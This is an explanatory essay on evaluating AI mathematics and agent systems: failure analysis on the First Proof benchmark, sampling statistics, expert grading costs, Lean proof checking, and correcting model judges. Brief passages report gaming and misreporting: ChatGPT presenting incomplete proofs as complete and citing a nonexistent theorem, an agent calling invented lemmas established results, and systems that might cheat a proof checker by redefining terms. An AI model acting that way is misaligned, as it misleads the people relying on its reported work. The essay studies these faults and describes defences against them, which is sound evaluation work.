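A system may fail a task it is capable of, and the cause may lie outside the model. ProofCouncil gave no answer to Problem 6 because of a technical fault in OpenAI's service. Momus's developers reported that software faults had corrupted at least four of its model calls. The four rejected answers to Problem 4, on maps between four-dimensional boxes, had little in common. ProofCouncil made progress beyond the published literature and stated plainly that it had no full proof. UCLA's harness proved an easier theorem, ChatGPT cited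 a nonexistent theorem nearly identical to the one it had to prove, and Momus began with two false inequalities. Each of these failures scores zero, but a developer would respond to each differently.

A recurring pattern suggests a mechanism to test. For example, according to Abouzaid and colleagues, five of the 22 failed answers included an open admission that they were incomplete. Three of these came from Momus, one from ProofCouncil, one from UCLA's harness, and none from ChatGPT, although five of its answers failed. OpenAI's prompt had included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved", which may have encouraged ChatGPT to present incomplete proofs as complete.

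This pattern may be due to chance. If the five admissions had been distributed at random among the 22 failed answers, there would have been about a 23% chance that none were in ChatGPT's. Momus's faulty software also inserted disclaimers into some outputs, so its admissions may have a different cause. An evaluator could test the idea by running ChatGPT on new problems with and without the instruction, and having referees count the admissions without knowing which answers came from which condition.

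*Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports two explanations for the three problems that no system solved. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team thought the systems lacked one unexpected idea in some cases, and in others had the right approach but could not carry out the details. Lauren Williams, one of First Proof's organisers, thought the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature.

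The registered statements contain two exceptions to Williams's explanation. Two systems solved Problem 6, although its contributors knew of little related literature and the closest paper used a very different argument. No system solved Problem 10, whose proof adapts a published argument about groups. These exceptions are a good reason to test the tendency before relying on it, though they don't refute it. Contributors could test it by writing pairs of problems with proofs of similar length, one close to a published argument and one far from any.

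Reading a small number of answers doesn't show precisely how common an error is. If one of ten randomly drawn answers contains an invented theorem, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of all such answers that contain one is 2% to 40%.

### How many answers reveal a type of failure

Reading is good at discovering that a type of failure exists, and the designer can calculate how good. If a share p of a system's answers contain the fault, the chance that n random answers all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding it at least once is therefore

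1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this to 95% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the smallest share that a reader is 95% likely to encounter.

| Answers read | Smallest share found with 95% probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 39 | 7.4% |
| 105 | 2.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Reading ten answers is enough to find a system's common faults, but it is a poor way to find rare and dangerous ones. If a fault occurs in 1% of answers, a sample of ten will miss it about 90% of the time. Davis and Aaronson tested GPT-4 on 105 problems, which could reveal much rarer faults than ten answers could, if the problems are treated as a random sample.

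The formula assumes that the answers are unrelated, but First Proof's 39 answers came from only ten problems, and some faults depend on the problem. Suppose one problem in ten leads every system to the same mistake. If the 39 answers were unrelated, a reader would have a 98% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. With only ten problems, the chance is 65%. A fault peculiar to one system also has only ten chances to appear, because the system gave ten answers.

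It also assumes that the reader always notices the fault. If she notices it with probability s, then p × s replaces p. If a fault occurs in 10% of answers, a reader who never misses it needs to read 29 answers for a 95% chance of finding it, and one who notices it 70% of the time needs to read 42. Adding a second, independent reader with the same 70% rate reduces the 42 to 32. For subtle errors like ChatGPT's on Problem 5, a reader from outside the field may have an s close to zero, and reading more answers won't make up for that.

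### When reading overturns an automated score

Transcripts matter for automated benchmarks too. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a pass or fail alone can mislead in three ways. Shortcuts and defects in the test can raise or lower the score, the score may not predict how useful the system is in practice, and it may not show harmful actions the system took along the way.

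SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, marks a solution correct if it passes the project's automated tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four people who maintain three such projects whether they would accept 296 AI-written contributions, as The Decoder describes. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. If they would also reject everything that fails the tests, a score of 60% would mean acceptable code on about 30% of tasks. METR does not treat this as a limit on what the systems can do, because the systems, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their code after feedback. The systems also date from 2024 and 2025.

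Automatic grading can also be too strict. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents work with live software services, people checked the automatic verdicts on one model's runs and recorded 975 judgments. The automatic grader had passed 53%, and the people passed 74%. They accepted half of the 461 that the grader had failed and rejected only 26 of the 514 that it had passed. *DynamicMCPBench* therefore treats its scores as lower bounds. The scores alone would not have been enough to make either correction or predict its direction.

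The ProofCouncil harness uses one copy of a model to write a proof and another to criticise it. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) reports that the critic made both kinds of error. It accepted the answer to Problem 8 that the referees later rejected, and it rejected every version of the answer to Problem 3 that they passed. When the team later gave the Problem 8 answer to the same model again, it identified the weak point but asked only for minor revisions. After seeing the human proof, it called the missing part substantial, and after reading the referees' reports, it agreed that the central claim was unproved.

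Reading the answers can also reveal a flaw in the problem. OpenAI notes that the tests in coding benchmarks are sometimes too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one particular change and they can reject other valid solutions. A problem can also be worded too loosely. When Schmitt and colleagues tried ProofCouncil on open problems from other mathematicians, two of the 21 reviewed answers correctly solved an easier reading of the question. ProofCouncil's critic was unlikely to catch this, since it interpreted the question the same way as its author.

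Faulty problems should be removed, but removing them can bias the score. Suppose a system solves six of ten problems, and the designer checks only the four failures for faults. If she finds two faulty problems and drops them, the score rises from 60% to 75%. One of the six solved problems may also be faulty, and dropping it would make the score five of seven, or 71%. The designer should check successes as closely as failures, remove any faulty problem from every system's score, and report the scores with and without the removed problems.

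*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) has the same limitation by design. It audits 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, so it can estimate how many of those runs actually succeeded, but not how often the benchmarks passed runs that should have failed.

### From comments to counts

Readers can turn referees' comments into data by assigning each answer to categories, which social scientists call *coding*. The designer should fix the categories before anyone reads the answers that will count toward the results. She can draft them from a pilot set or an earlier batch. Each category should describe something a reader can check, such as "the cited paper does not contain the claimed result" rather than "weak scholarship." An "other" category lets readers record kinds of failure the designer did not foresee.

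When readers invent categories after seeing the answers, they will nearly always find a difference between systems, even if only by chance. Suppose two equally good systems each give ten answers, and a reader compares them on twelve unrelated kinds of fault, each present in a fifth of the answers. There is an 87% chance that the systems will differ by three or more answers on at least one kind. A pattern found in one set of answers therefore needs to be confirmed in another. First Proof did this for attribution by scoring it separately in October, which confirmed the pattern.

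The order of the questions also matters. In the audit of computer-use agents, readers first decide whether each run marked as failed reflects a real failure, a scoring error, a broken task or insufficient evidence. They then diagnose what went wrong only in the real failures, so that they don't explain a mistake the agent never made.

Readers should not know which system wrote an answer or how a program scored it. They should see the answers in random order, because reading one answer affects how they read the next. First Proof's referees did not know the systems' names, but they compared answers to the same problem. One referee of Problem 1 reused a passage from the review of a similar answer.

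Two readers should then code every answer independently and compare results only after both have finished. The computer-use audit does this with two groups of people, who don't see each other's labels or those of two model judges. Where readers often disagree, the category probably needs a clearer definition. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found that some human ratings were quite subjective and that some judgments required a deep understanding of how the benchmark worked. Its automated scanners lacked that understanding too, and reported missing Python packages as a defect in one benchmark whose designers had left them out on purpose.

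If there are too many transcripts to read, the designer has to choose some. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests looking at runs that hit an error or nearly reached the maximum number of steps, and at successes that took suspiciously few steps and may have used a shortcut. This finds faults efficiently but makes them look more common than they are, so any estimate of their frequency requires a separate random sample.

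Coding records what an answer contains, not how the system produced it. A model's stated reasoning may not be what produced its answer, as Davis and Aaronson found with GPT-4. This hardly affects the verdict on a proof, since a valid proof is valid however the system arrived at it, but it does affect claims about causes. On Problem 2, the shared labels leave little doubt that the systems drew on Schwartz's paper. On Problem 1, two systems used ideas similar to those of the logician Dan Turetsky without citing him, and one referee wrote that *if* the system knew his work, the omission was serious. Logs can show whether a harness looked up a paper during the test, but not whether the paper was in the model's training data.

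Finally, the designer should publish every answer with its codes, including the dull ones, so that others can check whether the quoted examples are typical. First Proof released the answers, reports, logs and code, and Jiang and colleagues point out that this lets readers inspect the results problem by problem. However, companies can now practise on the published problems, so the next test needs new problems and experts willing to read a new set of answers.

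## What expert grading costs and how the cost grows

As an expert-graded evaluation gets larger, grading grows faster than any other part of the bill. If a designer gives n problems to s systems and has g experts read each answer, she pays roughly

cost = F + n × w + n × s × r + n × s × g × h × p.

F is the fixed cost of software, recruitment and organisation. Writing and checking one problem costs w, and running one system on one problem costs r. Each grader spends h hours on an answer and earns p an hour.

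Only the last term multiplies n, s and g together. Going from 10 problems, two systems and two graders to 20 problems, four systems and three graders raises the number of reports from 40 to 240, although the number of problems only doubles. Even with the same systems and graders, halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many problems, which quadruples every term except F.

### What First Proof spent

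First Proof publishes a table of what it cost to run the systems on each batch of ten problems. The table covers all four systems from June and three of the five from October.

| System | Batch | Cost of the run | Problems solved | Cost per problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | June | $117 | 5 | $23 |
| Momus | June | $1,014 | 1 | $1,014 |
| ProofCouncil | June | $3,186 | 6 | $531 |
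| UCLA's harness | June | $4,799 | 5 | $960 |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | $36 | 7 | $5 |
| ProofCouncil | October | $1,888 | 9 | $210 |
| Humanize | October | about $2,000 | 0 | – |

The cost of a run depends on how hard the problems are. ProofCouncil's nine problems in June cost between $36 and $951 each. The six it solved cost $1,240 in total, and the three it failed cost $1,945, probably because a harness keeps working when its own checks reject a proof. ChatGPT answered each problem in a single query, which cost between $8 and $16 whether or not the answer passed.

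The referees' time is harder to price because Abouzaid and colleagues describe their payment only as "modest research funding". Thirty referees met for two days in June to grade 39 answers. If they worked eight-hour days, they spent 480 hours in total, or about 12 hours per answer and roughly four to six hours per report. This leaves out the time of the editors, who worked unpaid, and of the experts who had refereed the human proofs before the test.

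June's four runs cost $9,116 in total. Grading them cost more than that if a referee's time is worth more than $19 an hour. For ChatGPT's ten answers, the break-even rate is about $1 an hour.

Published rates for expert time are far higher. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test built from the work of 44 occupations, values graders' time at median wages, or $47 an hour, and notes that this probably understates what such experienced people earn. *Metric Match* (2026) cites up to $500 an hour for oncologists. June's refereeing would be worth about $23,000 at the first rate and $240,000 at the second.

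Grading also makes up a growing share of the total cost. Between June and October, the cost of running ten problems fell by 69% for OpenAI's model and by 41% for ProofCouncil. But First Proof again brought thirty reviewers together for two days, this time to grade 45 answers.

The same imbalance exists outside benchmarks. In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. Of these results, 42% have Lean proofs. At June's rate of a day and a half per answer, refereeing the other 216 or so would take about 330 days of referees' time.

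### The price of a narrower interval

The next table shows what it would cost to measure a success rate of about 50% with greater precision. The estimates keep First Proof's ratio of three referees per problem, the two-day meeting and June's four systems. They price an hour of refereeing at $100, a round figure chosen for the example.

| Margin on either side | Problems | Referees | Days of refereeing | Grading | Running |
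|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 points | 10 | 30 | 60 | $48,000 | $9,000 |
| 20 points | 24 | 72 | 144 | $115,000 | $22,000 |
| 10 points | 96 | 288 | 576 | $461,000 | $88,000 |
| 5 points | 384 | 1,152 | 2,304 | $1,843,000 | $350,000 |

A 10-point margin of error requires about 290 referees, and a 5-point margin requires about 1,150, who would spend a combined ten working years on the grading. If the designer expects a success rate near 90%, she needs fewer problems, and the numbers drop to 105 and 414 referees. To detect a 5-point difference between two systems that disagree on one problem in five, she needs 620 problems and 1,860 referees.

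These figures count places to fill, and one person can fill several. If every referee took four problems, 288 people could grade all 384, but each would spend eight days instead of two. Referees who stayed in one field might also get faster. But First Proof needed several rounds of invitations to fill thirty places, and it would have to persuade later recruits who were less interested in the project. The straight-line estimate is therefore probably too low.

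It also leaves out the cost of the problems themselves, which First Proof gets at a heavy discount. The contributors to one of June's problems had spent four to five months on it for their own research, and a designer who commissioned such a problem would have to pay for those months. Gilbert recounts that the contributors debated whether they should be paid. Mathematicians tend to think of problems as belonging to the community and do this work for only travel and food, although a company would have to pay for it.

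### What other evaluations paid

Most evaluations need much less time per answer than First Proof, because the answers are shorter or the judgments simpler. At the cheap end, *RAVEL* (2026) paid 36 people with university training, mostly in the humanities and social sciences, $10 each for scoring nine texts written by language models. *QuArch* (2025) had 11 specialists mark 925 answers to questions about computer architecture as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Two experts graded each answer, and a third settled the 84 cases where they disagreed. The total was 1,934 grades, 30% fewer than if three experts had graded every answer, but still about 176 per expert. *QuArch* calls full manual grading "intractable" and uses the experts' grades to check a model judge.

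Medicine falls in between. HealthBench grades health advice against criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation, such as whether an answer tells the user to call an ambulance. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 80 of these conversations to Japanese medicine. The researchers planned an hour per case and paid physicians about 860,000 yen in total, or roughly 11,000 yen per case. They spent $60 on commercial models.

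| Evaluation | Experts | Work | Time or price |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RAVEL* | 36 | Scoring a text | About $1.10 per score |
| *QuArch* | 11 | Marking an answer | Two or three grades per answer |
| Hisada and colleagues | 8 | Adapting and reviewing a medical case | About 60 minutes and 11,000 yen per case |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | At least 5 per occupation | Comparing two pieces of professional work | 109 minutes and $86 for the first comparison |
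| First Proof, June | 30 | Refereeing a proof | About 12 hours per answer |

In GDPval, experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The published results cover 220 tasks. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, so every model needed 1,980 comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues report that a comparison took over an hour on average. At $47 an hour, grading costs at least $94,000 per model, or about $660,000 for the seven models they tested.

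The professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do a task. At median wages, that time was worth $361, so their work on all 220 tasks was worth about $79,000, which is less than the cost of grading a single model. The designer pays for that work once and can compare every later model with it.

For FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, the money goes into writing the problems instead of grading, because a program checks each answer. More than 60 mathematicians helped to write the set. A LessWrong commenter, flying buttress, estimated from job advertisements that the set cost between $400,000 and $2 million. The advertisements offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, plus $2,000 a month for full-time contributors. The estimate assumes about 1,000 problems, but the set had 350 before its 2026 revision, so per-problem fees alone would come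 to between $105,000 and $350,000.

Even at those prices, many of the problems were faulty. Epoch AI once knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of them, and in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* it assumed 10% to be cautious. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set. Of the fifty hardest problems, 19 needed correction or removal. A designer who relies on an answer key should therefore budget for checking it thoroughly, because no grader will read the answers and notice errors in the key.

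Legal expertise is expensive too. For CUAD, a 2021 collection of 510 contracts, law students labeled the documents and experienced attorneys reviewed the labels. Bowyer and colleagues report an estimated cost of about $2 million, or $3,900 per contract.

Comparing AI with people adds the cost of paying the people. For a FrontierMath competition, Epoch AI offered participants $150 each for four and a half hours, plus a share of a $10,000 prize pool. First Proof avoids this expense because its contributors have already solved the problems.

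### What money cannot buy

Few people can judge a proof in metric geometry, and a larger budget does not increase their number. Patwardhan and colleagues needed at least five experts in each of 44 occupations, and they accepted fewer than 10% of the people who applied to write tasks. Filling at least 220 places therefore took more than 2,200 applicants, in occupations that employ large numbers of people. Research mathematics has far fewer candidates per field, and they have other work to do. A higher fee may persuade more of them to take part, but if a designer lowers the required expertise to fill the places, the graders will miss subtle errors.

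Unpublished problems are also scarce. First Proof started with about twenty candidates to find ten problems for its second batch. At that rate, a set of 384 problems would need about 770 recent, unpublished results with short proofs. All the contributors would have to keep their results private until the test was over, which is a sacrifice for anyone whose career depends on publishing.

First Proof publishes the solutions, so it can use each problem only once. The cost of finding and checking problems therefore never falls the way it would for a reusable test.

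Models also change faster than experts can grade. First Proof held its second batch in June and its third in October, and plans a fourth for January 2027. At that pace, 384 problems would take about eleven years. The organisers could run all the systems in a few days and grade the answers afterwards, but grading would take nine months even with a two-day meeting every week. OpenAI's entry changed from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to GPT-6 Astra in the four months between June and October. A nine-month study could still score a system accurately, but most users would have replaced that system by the time the study ended.

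A large bill can also affect an evaluator's independence, because AI companies are among the few organisations willing to pay it. First Proof accepts unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models it tests. Its organisers run the tests and publish the full record. OpenAI had a larger role in FrontierMath. Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned and owns the problems, and that Epoch AI needs written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known these details.

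### Whether rubrics, short answers or reuse make it cheaper

All three can cut the bill substantially, but they also change what the score measures.

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for marking answers to one problem. Experts write it once per problem instead of grading each answer, which moves their work from the last term of the cost formula to n × w. If writing a rubric takes as much expert time as grading three answers, and a less qualified person or a model judge can apply it, the rubric starts saving money with the fourth system.

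Writing rubrics is still a large job. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, reports that HealthBench had 262 physicians write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or about 185 per physician. It describes the cost of expert-written rubrics as prohibitive and as their main limitation.

Adapting an existing rubric is cheaper than writing a new one. Hisada and colleagues had GPT-5.5 draft Japanese versions of HealthBench's criteria, and physicians rewrote only 4.4% of them from scratch. To test whether the physicians were needed, the researchers also graded 18 models using a plain machine translation. The ranking stayed roughly the same, and the average score moved by less than three points out of 100. However, 17.7% of the verdicts flipped on criteria that the adaptation had changed, compared with 7.3% when the same grader marked the same answers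 again. The machine translation was good enough to rank the models roughly, but not to identify wrong advice, because some answers lost points for advice that was correct in Japan.

Experts also disagree when they grade with a rubric. Two physicians independently judged whether answers met the Japanese criteria, and they agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgments, with a kappa of 0.51.

A more serious limitation is that a rubric covers only what its author thought of. ProofCouncil's essentially flawless answer to First Proof's Problem 5 would have earned few points under a rubric listing the steps of the contributors' own proof, because the answer took a different approach. A rubric with correctness and completeness as its criteria avoids this problem, but only an expert can apply it.

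Short answers reduce grading costs even further. FrontierMath problems require a Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number, and a program can check it in seconds. A set like this could have hundreds of problems without any referees, but the score would no longer show whether the system could justify its answers. On Problem 5, for example, ChatGPT's faulty proof would have received full marks under an answer key, as would ProofCouncil's, because both reached the correct conclusion.

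Formal proofs avoid this loss. *FrontierMath Erdős* requires systems to write their proofs in Lean, and a program checks every step. The main expense is then running the systems. Adamczewski and Bloom allowed each system $300 per problem, so running five systems on 68 problems could cost up to $102,000, more than ten times the cost of all First Proof's runs in June. The test also requires a formal statement of every problem, and it measures the ability to write a proof in Lean as well as the ability to find one.

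Giving the same problems to more systems spreads the cost of writing them. It probably also reduces the average time needed to grade an answer, since a referee who already understands a problem and its human proof needs less time for the next attempt. If a referee takes four hours to learn the problem and two hours to read each answer, grading one answer takes six hours and grading five takes 14, or 2.8 hours each.

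Testing several systems on the same problems is a good way to compare them, because it allows paired comparisons. But it doesn't narrow the confidence interval for any one system's score, which is still based on the same number of problems. If five systems each answer ten problems, the evaluator has 50 answers but learns no more about how any one system would do on other problems than if she had tested it alone.

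An evaluator that keeps its problems secret can reuse them for later systems. FrontierMath does this, but outsiders cannot inspect most of its problems, and the secrecy is incomplete. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 hardest problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch AI could check whether access helped only because it had withheld some problems. In two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 withheld problems (25%) and three of the other 28 (11%), so the results give no sign that access helped.

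## Automated scoring, and correcting it with a few expert grades

An automatic scorer checks less than an expert would, and what it leaves out depends on the kind of scorer.

| Scorer | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Whether the final answer matches | Faulty reasoning, mistakes in the key, correct answers in an unexpected form |
| Tests or a verifier program | Whether the code or object behaves as required in the cases tried | Faults outside the tests, valid solutions that the tests don't allow for |
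| Proof checker | Every step of a formal proof | Whether the formal statement asks the intended question, whether the ideas are new |
| Model judge | Whatever its instructions ask about, including reasoning and style | Errors that the judge can't recognise |

Verifier programs suit problems whose solution is an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a graph or a polynomial. Adamczewski and Bloom describe two benchmarks that use them for open problems in mathematics. Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so they don't fit this format. A verifier also can't confirm that the required object doesn't exist. One of the two benchmarks is FrontierMath: Open Problems. Its designers estimate that 10–40% of its 50 problems have no solution of the required kind, so even a perfect system might score as little as 60%. In July 2026 they removed two problems because the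 verifiers did not detect correct solutions reliably enough.

### Checking proofs by program

Lean is the strictest of these scorers because it accepts a proof only if every step follows. It also takes little time. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public service in which an open-weight model writes Lean proofs and revises them when Lean reports an error. The service proved 670 of the 672 competition problems in PutnamBench. Checking the proofs took 9% of the running time, while the model took 86%.

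In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loop on 353 Erdős statements, and it solved nine. Their system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, could run for up to 3,000 rounds on each statement, and each solved statement cost a few hundred dollars. Experts only had to confirm that the nine formal statements matched the original conjectures, and did not have to referee the proofs. With two referees per answer, as in First Proof, 353 answers would have needed 706 reports.

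The failed attempts had the same faults that First Proof's referees found in ordinary proofs. The agent often moved the whole difficulty into a helper lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words. In other attempts, the researchers found that it relied on lemmas it had invented and called established results. A referee has to notice such gaps in an ordinary proof, but in Lean the agent had to mark each unproved lemma with a placeholder, and the checker rejects any proof that still contains one.

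Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement matches the intended problem. Problems 125 and 741 on Bloom's website mention the "density" of a set, which has several definitions. The agent settled both problems under one definition. After the website's wording was changed to specify other definitions, the agent settled those versions too. Adamczewski and Bloom count the nine solved statements as belonging to seven problems, of which only four were unambiguously resolved.

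The experts checked only the solved statements, so they could not catch translation errors in the unsolved ones. If a volunteer had accidentally made a conjecture harder when translating it, the failed attempt would still have counted as a failure. For a separate set of 492 conjectures about integer sequences, a model wrote the formal statements, so as an automatic safeguard Tsoukalas and colleagues required the agent to first prove that each formal definition produced the sequence's known first terms. The agent proved 44 conjectures that a manual review found to be new and correctly stated.

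A system may also try to cheat the checker, for example by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore used a program called Comparator, which compiles each submission in isolation, requires the statement and every definition behind it to be identical to a trusted copy, and allows only Lean's three standard axioms.

A formal proof also doesn't show whether its ideas are new. GPT-6 Astra disproved one Erdős conjecture in all six of its attempts, and Lean accepted all six proofs. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought the proofs contained three distinct arguments, but wrote that forming a proper opinion would take time. A system may also get a low Lean score because Lean's library lacks standard results, which the system would have to prove first.

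### Precise scores for the wrong quantity

With 10,000 randomly drawn problems, the standard error is at most half a percentage point, but a fault in the scoring shifts the result as much as it would with ten problems. Suppose a scorer adds 4 percentage points to the score of a system whose true rate is about 50%. With 100 problems, the 95% interval is so wide that it contains the true rate 87% of the time. That falls to 28% with 1,000 problems and almost never happens with 10,000.

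Wrong answer keys have this effect. If a tenth of the keys are wrong, as Epoch AI once assumed for FrontierMath, a system that solves 90% of 10,000 problems will score about 81%, with an interval of 80% to 82%. The error is larger for stronger systems, so wrong keys also shrink the gaps between systems. A system that solves 20% of the problems loses two points, and one that solves all of them loses ten.

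Leaked problems, by contrast, raise scores. A system that can solve half of the problems by itself and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of all the problems will score 60%. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, report a possible case. Their benchmark has 615 questions from 238 business school cases, some about real companies and some about fictional ones. In finance, three leading models averaged 85.9% on real companies and 70.9% on fictional ones. Patel and colleagues suspect that the models had seen the real companies' figures in public filings or the press.

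The evidence for a leak is limited. Finance had only 32 questions about fictional companies, and it stood out among nine disciplines. In six of the nine, models did at least as well on fictional companies as on real ones. A search of large public training datasets found no copies of the case materials, although companies also train on data that outsiders can't search. A stronger test would be to change the names and figures in the real cases and give both versions to the same models.

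Open problems offer some protection against leaks, since there is no solution to memorise until somebody publishes one. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest that evaluators then drop any conjecture resolved before a model's training data ends, and compare all models on the rest.

A correct final answer can also come from a faulty argument. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) recounts how ChatGPT drafted a proof and Aristotle, an automatic prover, translated it into Lean. The mathematicians noticed a gap in the draft only after the formal proof was complete. One of the draft's functions sent different inputs to the same output, which the argument did not allow. They translated the Lean proof back into ordinary language and found that Aristotle had replaced the function with one that worked. ChatGPT's draft would have passed a check against an answer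 key because the result is true. The formal proof established that result, but not that the draft's argument was correct.

Faults of this kind can be much larger than the sampling error. For example, METR found that maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written code that had passed its tests.

### How closely model judges match experts

Model judges can assess answers that no answer key or test could cover. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes two common ways to use them. A judge can pick the better of two answers, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 for five systems to 435 for thirty. It can also score one answer at a time, which takes fewer judgments but may miss small differences, and the scores may shift if the evaluator switches to a different judge.

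In that study, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other, according to *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026). The same paper describes a test in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10. Compared with human scores, its scores fell into only three distinct groups (1–2, 3–5 and 6–10), so a ten-point scale looks more precise than it is.

The 2023 result does not hold for every kind of answer. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) points out that more sophisticated answers need stronger judges. Judges are also sensitive to the wording of the instructions and the order of the answers (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026), and other studies have found that they favour long or confident answers and their own writing.

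In Patel and colleagues' benchmark, a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked every answer against a checklist based on the instructor's solution. To check its scores, three people with experience of grading business cases each wrote their own checklist and marked answers before seeing the model's score. On the ten answers that all three marked, their scores came within ten points of each other 46.7% of the time, and the model's came within ten points of theirs 40% of the time. Ten answers are too few to show that the model is nearly as good as another grader, because they give only 30 pairs of scores for each comparison, and the two rates differ by just two pairs.

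Despite the similarity, the judge was also more lenient than the graders, by 6.4 points on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% on the full benchmark, with a 95% interval of 87.1% to 89.7%. If the same leniency applied to the model's answers, the graders would have given it 82%, well below the interval. Allowing for questions that share a case would widen the interval by perhaps a sixth, far too little to include 82%.

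Patel and colleagues also had three different models judge the answers of the three leading systems. All three judges put the systems in the same overall order, although they ranked the answers identically on only 35% of individual questions. The overall rankings may therefore be sound, but the scores could still be too high, because the judges could all be too lenient. Judges that only check whether an answer contains each point on a checklist also won't penalise false claims elsewhere in the answer.

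Some errors arise before the judge starts to grade. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used models to grade calculus quizzes from nearly 800 students. A model first had to transcribe the handwriting, and about 12% of its transcriptions were not good enough for grading. The grading models also sometimes took points off correct mathematics because the work was untidy. Their grades agreed strongly with those of teaching assistants, but Yu and colleagues note that many partly correct solutions have no single true grade.

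Automated judges are attractive despite these faults because a designer can reuse the same one next year. *EuroExec* (2026), an expert-graded test of executive decisions, recommends human grading for open-ended tasks but warns that its organisers will lose access to the experts over time. New graders would give somewhat different scores, so adding a new model properly would require repeating the whole study.

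### Why high agreement is not enough

Many researchers check an LLM judge against a small set of human grades, report high agreement, and then treat all the judge's scores as if people had given them. Arawjo (2026) argues in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that this is never safe.

Suppose two systems each solve half of their problems. The judge grades the first system's answers perfectly but passes a tenth of the second's wrong answers, perhaps because they are longer. The second system will then score about 55%. Although the judge agrees with the experts on 97.5% of all answers, a standard test will show a significant difference between the systems about 61% of the time if each answers 1,000 separate problems, and almost every time if each answers 10,000.

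Arawjo simulated many such cases. For scores on a rating scale, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement between judge and humans was 0.80 to 0.90 on common measures, a range usually called "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge has little random error to hide its bias. For pass-or-fail grades, higher agreement reduced the risk, but in one case with a kappa of 0.81, false findings still occurred about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

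### Correcting the judge with expert grades

A designer who has many answers and a few expert grades can use the grades to measure the judge's bias and subtract it. This is *prediction-powered inference*. The judge marks N answers, and experts grade another n, which the judge marks too. The estimate is

(judge's average over the N answers) + (average of expert's grade minus judge's grade over the n answers).

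If the judge is too lenient by six points on average, the first part will be six points too high and the second part will average minus six. The sum is right on average whatever the judge's bias, provided that both groups of answers are random draws from the same set. Since the two groups are separate, their errors are independent and the variances add:

variance = σ²(judge)/N + σ²(difference)/n.

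Here σ²(judge) is the variance of the judge's marks across answers, and σ²(difference) is the variance of the difference between the expert's and the judge's marks.

Suppose N = 1,000, n = 100, the system passes half the time, and the judge is wrong on 10% of answers, too strict as often as too lenient. The variance of the judge's marks is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The gap is 0 for 90% of answers, 1 for 5% and −1 for 5%, so its variance is 0.1. The variance of the estimate is 0.25/1,000 + 0.1/100 = 0.00125, which makes the standard error 3.5 points. The 100 expert grades alone would give a standard error of 5.0 points, and without the judge, experts would have to grade 200 answers to reduce it to 3.5.

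For example, the judge might pass 520 of the 1,000 answers. Among the 100 that experts also grade, it wrongly passes seven and wrongly fails three, so its pass rate there is four points too high. The corrected score is 52% − 4%, or 48%, with a 95% interval of about 41% to 55%.

Most of the remaining error comes from the experts' small sample. Even if the judge marked a million answers, the standard error would fall only to 3.2 points.

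The plain correction can make the estimate less precise when a system fails most of the problems. If the true pass rate is 5%, a judge that misgrades one answer in ten will pass 14%. The correction removes this bias, but its standard error is 3.2 points, compared with 2.2 for the 100 expert grades alone. The judge's mistakes far outnumber the system's successes, so its grades mostly add noise.

A refinement called *power tuning* solves this by multiplying all the judge's marks by a weight between 0 and 1, which is small when the judge is uninformative. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's marks and the experts' grades. If the experts' n answers are among the N that the judge marked, as they usually are, the best weight makes the n expert grades worth

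n/(1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

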